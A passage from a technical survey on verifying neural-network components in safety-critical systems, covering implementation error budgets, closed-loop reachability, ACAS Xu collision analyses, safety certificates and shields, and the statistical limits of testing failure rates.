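The faults that such tools look for do occur. Some networks replace ReLU with SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which always rises with x. Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. In the plant, a risk score that passes through SoftSign may therefore not be monotonic in temperature, even if it is monotonic mathematically. The drop is minute and matters only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold, but a proof that uses monotonicity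 to replace thousands of checks with one should leave a margin for it.

### Preserving the meaning through implementation

Code verifiers cannot yet handle whole networks, so engineers usually verify the model and then show that the program behaves closely enough like it. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA with the draft aviation standard ED-324 in mind.

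They first consider two more extreme options. The developer could repeat every verification step on the target computer, but would then need a way to correct the program if a property no longer held. Alternatively, the developer could work out exactly how the training software performs each calculation and copy it, but this is very expensive and must be redone for each new version of that software.

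Their own method is to set an error budget. Let f be the correct answer, f₁ the trained model and f₂ the program on the target computer. The largest errors are related as follows:

largest |f − f₂| ≤ largest |f − f₁| + largest |f₁ − f₂|

If the requirement allows an error of 0.05 and the trained model is off by at most 0.04, the program may differ from the model by at most 0.01. The researchers derive similar limits for other measures, such as the average error and the share of correct classifications.

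How small the difference is depends on how precisely the developer describes the model to the people who implement it. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which adds detail to the previous one:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a number is too large for them |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
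| SL3 | The assignment of operations to the hardware, and the rounding rules, so that the results match bit for bit |

A model that meets its requirement by a wide margin can use a lower level. If the model only just meets the requirement, the program has to reproduce it almost exactly, and the developer must do the extra work to reach a higher level. In tests on industrial examples, programs with reduced precision or on embedded computers could still meet the original requirements.

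However, they calculate these errors on a set of recorded inputs, so a small difference there does not guarantee a small difference everywhere. To transfer a formal proof, the developer needs a limit ε on the difference for every input in the region:

if f₁ ≥ m and |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε throughout the region, then f₂ ≥ m − ε

For the shutdown network, the margin m is 0.3 and the bound on rounding errors ε is 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the program obeys the rule too. This bound grows with the number of operations and the size of the weights, so in larger networks it may exceed the margin.

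A fixed environment makes it easier to find such a limit. According to Szász and colleagues, bounds on the output remain valid for the deployed program if the order of operations never changes and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of digits after the point and lets developers bound the rounding error. A shutdown function with a few inputs has little need for a graphics processor, so its developers can choose a simple processor that performs one operation at a time.

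Ordinary tests on the target computer are a useful addition to verification. The verifiers missed the hidden behaviour in the digit classifiers, but a few dozen test images would have exposed the version that fails in 32-bit arithmetic, because it gets nearly every image wrong at that precision. The tests must use exactly the configuration that will run in the plant. For the network whose behaviour depended on how many images it processed at once, tests with ten images at a time would not have shown how it handles a single image.

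## Learned controllers: proving behaviour over time

A proof about the shutdown function only has to cover the function's output, because a shutdown ends the process. The coolant controller has to act repeatedly, and each action affects the next temperature it receives. The controller and the physical process it acts on form a closed loop. The requirement that the temperature stay below 0.8 is a property of this loop.

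The ACAS Xu rules in the previous section each concern a single decision. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that a system can satisfy such rules and still be unsafe, because the rules do not cover how the aircraft responds or what the system advises later. For example, a turn may come too late, or the next advisory may reverse it.

Checking every sequence of decisions separately is infeasible. If a controller chooses one of five advisories each second, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences over 20 seconds. Checking only short sequences is not enough either, because control decisions that each look harmless can add up to a failure that appears only after a long delay (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025, *RampoNN*).

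### Following all states at once

Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of single runs. Engineers supply a set of starting states and a model of the process, which gives the next state for every state and action. The tool then repeats three steps:

1. Bound the controller's outputs for the current set of states.
2. Use the process model to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
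3. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, continue from the new set.

Suppose that x is the number of degrees by which the reactor exceeds its target temperature, and that the controller is a single neuron that sets the coolant flow to ReLU(x). The process model is:

x(next) = x − 0.5·ReLU(x)

The reactor starts somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1 and must never cool to −0.4. Since ReLU(x) = x for all these states, each step simply halves x. But a tool that uses plain intervals gets a very different result:

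| Step | True range | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.125 | −1.5 to 1 |

The lower bound of −0.5 combines x = 0 with a flow of 1, but the controller sets that flow only at x = 1. Such an error affects one result in a single network, but in a closed loop it grows until the bounds are useless, because each step starts from the inflated set of the previous one.

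Tools therefore keep the controller's output as a formula in terms of the state. If the tool records that the flow equals x, it can substitute this into the process model and get x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which gives the true range. Larger networks have no such simple formula, but tools can instead bound the output with straight lines above and below it. CROWN-Reach, a tool based on α,β-CROWN, combines these lines with polynomial approximations of the process to compute the next set.

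A real process also keeps changing between the controller's decisions, so a full proof has to cover that time. If the bounds are too loose, the tool can split the set of starting states, as it can with a single network.

Splitting also shows where a controller is safe. Researchers used reachability on an emergency braking system with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, searching step by step for the critical starting condition at which they could no longer prove safety. This is more useful than a bare "not proven" because engineers can restrict the system to the conditions the proof covers.

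### What the tools can prove in 2026

An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for processes that neural networks control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. These are some of the results for three of them:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance for 5 s | Proof, 3 s | Proof, 3 s | Proof, 0.5 s |
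| Drone reaches its target height within 5 s | Proof, 33 s | Proof, 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Double pendulum stays within limits for 1 s | Undecided | Proof, 67 s | Proof, 825 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, ordinary training | Proof, 412 s | Proof, 135 s | Undecided |
| Same robot task, training for robustness | Proof, 2 s | Proof, 22 s | Proof, 8 s |
| Aeroplane stays within limits for 2 s | Counterexample, 7 s | Counterexample, 6 s | Counterexample, 2 s |
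| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking, 40 s | Undecided | Not reported | Undecided |

CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 22 problems for which it reported a result, and CORA 21 of 23, one of them only for a smaller set of starting states. But the controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The verdicts had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster.

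Training can make a controller much faster to verify. The second robot controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first.

Behaviour over long sequences of decisions remains difficult to prove. One benchmark requires a controller to balance a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which takes 500 rounds of approximation. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after shrinking each range of starting values to 40% of its width. The docking problem has a simple process and a fairly small controller, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. Simulations look stable, yet CORA's computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach proved the requirement only after halving the range of starting speeds.

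### Collisions that the ACAS Xu rules do not rule out

Two studies of ACAS Xu examine whether the aircraft actually stay apart. In both, coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other counts as a failure, and the other aircraft is assumed to fly straight at a constant speed.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, worked forwards from the moment the sensors detect the other aircraft at 8,000 feet. They fixed both speeds, put both aircraft at the same altitude, and divided the possible positions and headings into 198,764 small sets. After about 12 days of computing, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only about 75% of those where the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right.

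The remaining 9.7% of states do not necessarily lead to collisions, because the bounds may be too loose. The researchers suggest switching to a more robust controller in those states.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions and allowed the full range of speeds. Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the tool can run the network on each one, however large the network is. When the tool finds a path to a collision, the researchers replay it on the original system without rounding.

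They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180° to 180°. Those two angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different inputs. All of these collisions happened with perfect sensors and with every advisory obeyed immediately.

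Random testing would probably have missed the more unusual cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, every collision involved an ACAS Xu aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the aircraft flying at 882 feet per second. In another 150 million encounters with converging altitudes, only about seven ended in collision.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft with ACAS Xu to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. This proof applies only if engineers build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second could cross the entire danger zone between checks, so the proof would need to be extended to continuous time, which Bak and Tran consider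 possible. The analysis by Clavière and colleagues already covers every instant.

No current verification method is best in every respect. A comparison of methods for collision avoidance, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), found that none was both complete and scalable.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A proof that cruise control is safe for 5 seconds does not show that it is safe after that. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object to such time-limited proofs because a car's safety must not depend on the length of the trip.

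In the reactor example, one step is enough to prove safety forever. Every state between 0 and 1 leads to a state between 0 and 0.5, which is still between 0 and 1, so the temperature can never leave this range. A barrier function expresses the same argument for more complicated processes. It assigns a number B(x) to each state and must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
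- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x(next)) ≤ 0.

The process starts where B is at most 0 and can never cross to where B is positive. For the reactor, B(x) = x² − x works. It is at most 0 exactly when x lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.56 at the unsafe value −0.4.

A Lyapunov function proves that the process approaches its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. For the reactor, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step as long as x is positive. This also proves that x must be below 0.01 within seven steps.

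Few people could guess such a function for a process with ten variables, so developers can train a second neural network to represent it. A verifier then checks the conditions for every state, and any counterexample it finds becomes new training data. The training does not have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on the final check. This check covers a single step, so errors don't accumulate, but it requires a model of the process that is valid for every state where B is at most 0.

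Verifiers can already do this for small controllers, as the certificate problems in the 2026 neural network verification competition showed. Processes that change continuously have been harder. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had verified learned certificates for such processes except with simple linear controllers. *Near optimal control with reachability and safety guarantees* describes an anti-lock braking system with an automatically constructed certificate. The researchers trained the controller to minimize the braking distance, then proved that the vehicle always stops and calculated a limit on the distance.

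Teuber and colleagues avoid learning a certificate by reusing proofs from control theory. Engineers first prove that a process stays safe forever if the controller always chooses from certain permitted actions, such as braking whenever the car ahead is too close. The network then has to satisfy only one property:

if the state is in the proven region, then f(state) is a permitted action

Unlike the ACAS Xu rules, this rule comes from a proof about the whole process. It still applies to single decisions, so a verifier for single networks can check it if the verifier can handle the nonlinear formulas that physics usually produces.

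The researchers applied this method to networks that tell pilots to climb or descend. Each network covers one previous advisory, and the researchers checked eight of them for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Two passed, after 17 and 21 minutes. The other six each had between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, the two networks that had passed also failed.

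### Trained policies in a random environment

Probabilistic model checking accounts for how likely events are, which certificates and reachability do not. It works for trained policies as well as written rules. The policy determines the action in each state, and the model of the environment gives the probabilities of what happens next.

A network receives continuous readings, but a model checker needs a finite number of states. Engineers can divide the range of readings into cells and use a network verifier to find every action the network might choose in each cell. If a cell has several possible actions, the model checker bases its result on the worst one.

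Suppose that the network sometimes chooses full coolant flow and sometimes half flow in the cell "hot", with these results:

| Flow | Back to normal | Still hot | Overheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Half | 80% | 16% | 4% |

With full flow every time, the chance that the reactor overheats before it returns to normal is 1/(1 + 90), or 1.1%. With half flow, it is 4/(4 + 80), or 4.8%. The checker can guarantee only that the true chance is at most 4.8%, but smaller cells could tighten this limit.

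Such a result comes closer to the failure rates in IEC 61508 than any other proof about a controller. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) seeks one for aircraft collision avoidance. The paper mentions the alternative of turning the policy into a decision tree, which is easier to check, but cites an earlier finding that neural networks performed better on this task and needed much less storage.

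The method requires the most knowledge of the environment, since engineers have to know which outcomes are possible and how likely each one is.

### Shields

A shield checks every action that a reinforcement-learning agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose the reaction raises the temperature by at most 0.04 per step, while half flow lowers it by 0.02 and full flow by 0.05. At t = 0.77, the agent proposes closing the valve. The temperature could then rise to 0.81, so the shield blocks the action and chooses half flow, which keeps the temperature at 0.79 or below.

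The shield must also ensure that a safe action will remain available. This is easy for the reactor because full flow always lowers the temperature by at least 0.01 per step. If full flow provided only 0.03 of cooling, the temperature could rise by 0.01 per step even with the valve fully open, and no shield could keep the reactor below 0.8 forever. For a car in an emergency, the calculation has to include the obstacles and the limits of the tyres. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a form of reachability analysis to determine whether a vehicle can stay safe from its current state despite disturbances.

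During training, a shield blocks the agent's dangerous actions, which matters if the agent practises on real equipment. The shield has to stay in place after training, because an agent that never experienced the results of a blocked action may still propose it. Engineers need to know the worst that each action can do to the process, but they don't need to know anything about the network, so a shield works even for networks far too large to verify. However, a shield doesn't make the agent competent, and it needs an accurate measurement of the current state.

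### When the process differs from the model

All these methods depend on a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* states that a proof gives confidence "only if reality matches the verified model", and that even the best models are incomplete.

A small difference in how a controller is modelled can change the verdict, as one ARCH-COMP benchmark shows. The controller has to bring a pendulum into a given range within half a second. Three tools modelled it as acting every 0.05 seconds, as specified, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a counterexample.

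One reply is to include the errors in the model. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), for instance, allows for noise in both the measurements and the process. For the reactor, the model might become:

x(next) = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

The temperature still never rises above 1. But if x is negative, the coolant flow is zero, and nothing in the model warms the reactor again. If w is −0.1 at every step, a reactor that starts at x = 0 reaches the unsafe value of −0.4 after four steps. The earlier proof was correct, but it did not show that even small disturbances could make the reactor unsafe.

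Disturbances had a similar effect on an airship controller that Teuber and colleagues trained. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its range, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. Results also depend on how people are assumed to behave. In one ARCH-COMP encounter between two aircraft, the tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a collision if the pilot always chooses the worst.

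This reply works only if the limits on the disturbance are realistic. Tsujio and colleagues replace the process with a neural network trained to imitate it, and assume they are given a limit on the network's error. One ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple model of a car, limits the error in acceleration to 0.0001, which is probably far too small for a real road. Wider limits make a proof more credible but harder to obtain, and may allow a counterexample.

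Still, a limit on the model's error is easier to defend than a claim that the model is exact, because engineers can compare the limit with measurements from the plant. This works well for a reactor vessel or a braking system, whose physics is well understood, but much less well for pedestrians.

The objection is also weaker against counterexamples than against proofs. Bak and Tran assume that sensors are perfect and that aircraft obey advisories immediately, and both assumptions favour ACAS Xu. If a system causes collisions under these conditions, there is little reason to think it is safe under worse ones.

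Another option is to compute the reachable states during operation, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) examines for autonomous vehicles. The calculation starts from the measured state instead of all possible states, and only has to cover the next few seconds. Engineers can also widen the assumed limits on the disturbance when measurements start to deviate from predictions.

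However, the answer has to arrive in time. In the cruise control benchmark, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and the fastest tool needed 0.12 seconds to predict the next 5 seconds. A shorter horizon might therefore work for a process this simple, but not for the drone, which took the fastest successful tool 33 seconds. The calculation also relies on a model. If the brakes have lost half their force and nobody has noticed, the predicted stopping distance will be wrong until the car brakes.

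## Tasks without a written specification: testing and failure rates

Most proofs about controllers assume that the measured state is correct. If the state comes from a camera, the proof depends on a network that recognises objects in images. Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what counts as a person, so people define the task by labelling example photographs. Developers train the network on some of these, and testers check its decisions on the rest.

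Suppose a driverless truck in a factory yard must brake whenever its camera shows a person in its path. Each time someone steps in front of it counts as one demand. Tests can support an upper limit on the probability that the truck fails on a demand drawn from the conditions of use, but they can't prove that it will always brake.

Machine learning researchers call this probability the generalisation error. It is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. An estimate for the network can therefore go straight into the calculation for the whole safety function, alongside the figures for the camera and the brakes.

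### How many tests a claim needs

If the network fails on each demand with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For a function that runs continuously with λ failures per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same steps give λ ≈ 3/t.

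| Claim at 95% confidence | Testing without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² per demand | 300 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per demand | 300,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours, or 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The 95% describes the test procedure, which passes a network that misses the target at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a network which passed meets the target. For example, if a developer submits only networks that miss the target, every network that passes also misses it.

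Networks that are better than the target failure rate often fail a test campaign that allows no failures. If the target is 10⁻⁴, a network with half that rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need about 47,000 tests.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

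Two 1993 papers on conventional software made this limit widely known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

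One shortcut is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs that programmers have already found and fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. This doesn't help a flight control system that processes ten inputs per second, because its computer is already busy. But a system that receives one input per month and needs a tenth of a second to process it would reach the same target in 16 days. Butler and Finelli exclude such systems as outside their subject, but many safety functions are closer to this case. At one second per simulated demand, testing an emergency shutdown with 30,000 demands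 would take just over eight hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with this probability:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

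A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. In data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution, so testing would find few of them.

Many readers concluded that testing can never support a claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set such a limit, because any limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the list of right answers. Targets have also become stricter, from 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B to 10⁻⁹ for that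 of a proposed later design.

### How the assumptions fail

The formula 3/n assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. If the truck's network misses everyone under a large umbrella, and one test in 100,000 includes such a person, the network would have a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. On a rainy day, when one person in ten is under a large umbrella, it would miss 10% of the people in the yard.

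The tests must also be independent. A video at 30 frames per second yields 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but if the same 20 people walk through the yard in that time, the frames are closer to 20 tests than to 30,000. Twenty tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 14%.

Wrong labels can add false failures to the count and hide real ones. In a test of 30,000 images, a network that fails once in 10,000 demands makes about three real errors, but if one label in 1,000 is wrong, about 30 images are mislabelled. Testers can re-examine every apparent failure, but if the labeller and the network both overlooked the same dark figure, the test counts as a pass and nobody re-examines the image.

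Finally, the software must stay the same, so the count starts again at zero after retraining. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a developer submits 20 versions that are all slightly worse than the target, and each faces 30,000 new tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same images weakens the result further, because each correction fits the network more closely to them.

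### What the MLEAP project found

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a project on how developers could show that these assumptions hold for aircraft. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of about €1.46 million, according to EASA, and the EU's research programme paid for it. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) covers three uses:

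| Use | Target |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions | 10% word error rate |
| Finding damage to aircraft in images | 95% accuracy |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Complete agreement with the original tables |

The damage target shows how far such tasks are from the figures in IEC 61508. An error rate of 5% is 500 times 10⁻⁴, so a network like this can assist an inspector but can't replace one. The consortium also asks how these errors are distributed, which matters more than the average rate if they all involve the same kind of crack.

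The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools it tried could isolate even a few of them, and the methods gave no useful results for speech. The basic obstacle is that nobody can measure how representative a sample is without knowing the true distribution. Developers also add extra examples of rare cases so that the network learns them, but this changes the data's natural proportions, so a failure rate measured on such data is not the rate in use.

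On **generalisation**, the project tested bounds that limit how much worse a network can be on new inputs than on its training data. The simplest bound of this kind, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and M is the number of different networks training could have produced. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so M is 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. With a million examples, the bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by 38 percentage points. For the image classifier VGG16, with 138 million parameters, it allows 3,900 points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

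Researchers have found much tighter bounds. The consortium reports that some give precise results for moderately sized networks but remain inconclusive for deep ones. Certain measures based on the size of the weights gave better values for networks that generalised worse. A good bound lets developers make a claim without setting aside test data, but only about the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data.

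For robustness, the consortium rates statistical tests as suitable for measuring stability, bias and variance. It rates only formal methods as suitable for reachability. The properties that formal methods can prove are mostly local, so the consortium recommends combining them with statistical tests. It would consider field trials and expert judgement by themselves only for low-criticality applications.

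### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a network's output. If the truck's network estimates the distance to a person, engineers can measure its error on 99 calibration images and sort the errors by size. Suppose the 95th smallest is 0.8 metres. The error on a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than 0.8 metres. The truck can then brake as if the person were 0.8 metres closer.

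With N calibration errors and a permitted failure probability α, the margin is the error at this rank:

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method works for networks of any size and assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the images carries no information. For α = 10⁻⁴, engineers need at least 9,999 images. With that minimum, the margin equals the largest error among them, so one very large error can make the margin too wide to be useful. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If a tenth of them show the yard at night, the margin could hold for 99% of the daytime images and only 60% of the night images and still reach 95% overall.

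Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. Engineers can divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. If a 5% chance of failure is permitted over 90 steps, each step needs a margin that holds with 99.94% probability, and such a margin tends to be very wide.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats whole runs as the unit instead and calculates a separate margin for each region of the state space. A reachability tool then combines these margins with the physics. The researchers tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that is too weak to climb a hill without first gaining momentum, with a network reading the car's position from blurred images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions,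 1,500 to set the margins and 2,000 to test them.

With seven regions and a target of 95%, the margins held throughout 95.2% of the test runs. The computed ranges of possible states were 21% narrower than with the best time-dependent margins, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The guarantee still allows one run in 20 to exceed the margins, and the proof doesn't cover those runs, though not all of them end in an accident.

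### Searching simulations for failures

A simulator can generate far more demands than a factory yard, and the labels are reliable because the program placed the person in the scene. Engineers can also search for failures with an optimiser that varies the lighting, clothing and walking speed, keeps the cases in which the truck stopped latest, and varies those again. This finds counterexamples efficiently. If the search finds none, however, engineers can't use the number of attempts as n in the formula, because the search did not draw them from the conditions of use.

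Rare-event sampling runs extra simulations in rare conditions and weights the results by how often those conditions naturally occur. Suppose that one demand in 1,000 occurs in heavy rain at night. Engineers run 5,000 of their 10,000 simulations in these conditions, and 50 of those fail. The failure probability in these conditions is then about 1%, which adds 0.001 × 1% = 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure probability. Ordinary sampling would have included only about ten such cases, probably without a failure.

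The other 5,000 simulations cover ordinary conditions. If none of them fail, they support only a claim that the failure probability in those conditions is at most 6 in 10,000. A claim of 1 in 10,000 still needs about 30,000 ordinary cases. The method saves work only where engineers already know which conditions are dangerous and how common they are.

Another version splits a rare event into stages, such as coming within five metres of a person, then within one metre, then hitting them. If 1% of all runs reach the first stage and 1% of the runs at each stage reach the next, the probability of a collision is one in a million. A few thousand runs per stage can be enough to estimate this, because each stage restarts from situations that earlier runs reached. The method works for failures that develop gradually. If a network recognises a person in one posture but not in another, the failure has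 no earlier stages to detect. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software in general, which fails because of specific combinations of events rather than rising stress.

Both versions estimate the failure rate in the simulator. To apply these estimates to the real yard, engineers need separate evidence that the network makes the same mistakes on simulated and real images.

### Why covering every neuron proves little

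Testers of ordinary software track which statements their tests execute, since a test can't reveal a fault in a statement that never runs. Researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks, for example by counting how many neurons the tests activate.

The three-neuron shutdown network, whose output always equals t − 0.5, shows the weakness of this measure. Two tests, one at t = 0.9 and p = 0.1 and the other at t = 0.1 and p = 0.9, activate all three neurons. If training had produced a final constant of −0.85 instead of −0.5, the faulty network would still pass both tests with full coverage, but it would keep the reactor running at t = 0.82.

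Bensalem and colleagues explain that a neuron, unlike a variable in a program, has no clear meaning, so coverage may be uncorrelated with the property that testers care about. Testers can still use low coverage as a sign that their tests are too similar, but they cannot infer a failure rate from high coverage.

### Using what engineers already know

When testing alone is too weak, prior evidence must be very strong to make up for it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that for an assessor to expect a median of a million hours to the next failure after only 1,000 hours of testing, they essentially have to believe in the million hours beforehand. A developer's record is rarely strong enough to justify that belief. If all ten of a developer's past projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%.

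The result depends on the prior, so an optimistic assessor can choose a favourable one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, guard against this by calculating the worst case over a collection of priors.

For instance, an assessor might claim only that a function has at least a 50% probability of never failing. After n failure-free tests, the probability of another n without failure is then at least 83%, compared with 50% for an observer with no prior knowledge. The 83% is for the worst case, in which a function that can fail had a 41% chance of passing the first n tests. A function with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would probably pass the next n tests too.

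This approach suits software that may be perfect. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice and proofs are evidence that software may be perfect, rather than evidence of any particular failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this applies to machine learning, because failures of trained models are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real-world task seems unlikely. Their objection is convincing for the truck's camera but much weaker for a shutdown network with two inputs, because engineers can prove that network's most important property.

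### Verifying a whole system with a camera

Recent studies try to combine statistics about the camera with proofs about the rest of the system, as Geng and colleagues do. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into tiles and measures how often the network makes each error in each tile. Because a finite sample leaves uncertainty, it calculates a range for each error's probability. A probabilistic model checker then uses the worst value in every range.

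The first test of this approach used a simulated agent that had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Noisy estimates of the target's position replaced a camera, and the model used 576 tiles with 200 estimates per tile. In one comparison, the model checker guaranteed a success rate of only 58%, although the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each of four test sets. In a separate test, using smaller tiles raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee may therefore be due to a coarse model rather than a bad system.

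For Mountain Car with noisy images, the guaranteed chance of reaching the goal was 99.9%. That figure applies to a car already on the final slope and moving towards the goal at top speed, which is far easier than starting from the valley.

The researchers also address changed conditions by collecting new data and calculating how probable it is that the new environment fits the old ranges. In the first experiment, this probability was between 65% and 78% for the four unchanged environments and zero for ten altered ones, in which the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller changes, where engineers would need the most help, because they couldn't determine whether those environments still fitted the model.

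Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a small network that draws the scene, as in the competition benchmark on the distance to a vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the state of the car and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting, and a verifier can cover every combination within set limits. The car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The researchers divided the starting distances, up to 60 metres, and the starting speeds, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. They searched each cell for a collision by simulation and tried to prove the rest safe:

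| Images | Method | Proven safe | Collision found | Undecided | Hours on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The greyscale tests used an older image generator from previous work. Almost all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

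Only a small part of the large number of collisions is due to the networks. Most were unavoidable, because the benchmark includes situations such as an obstacle a few metres ahead at full speed. At the model's maximum deceleration of 7.93 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. By this formula, no controller could avoid a collision from about 32% of the starting states.

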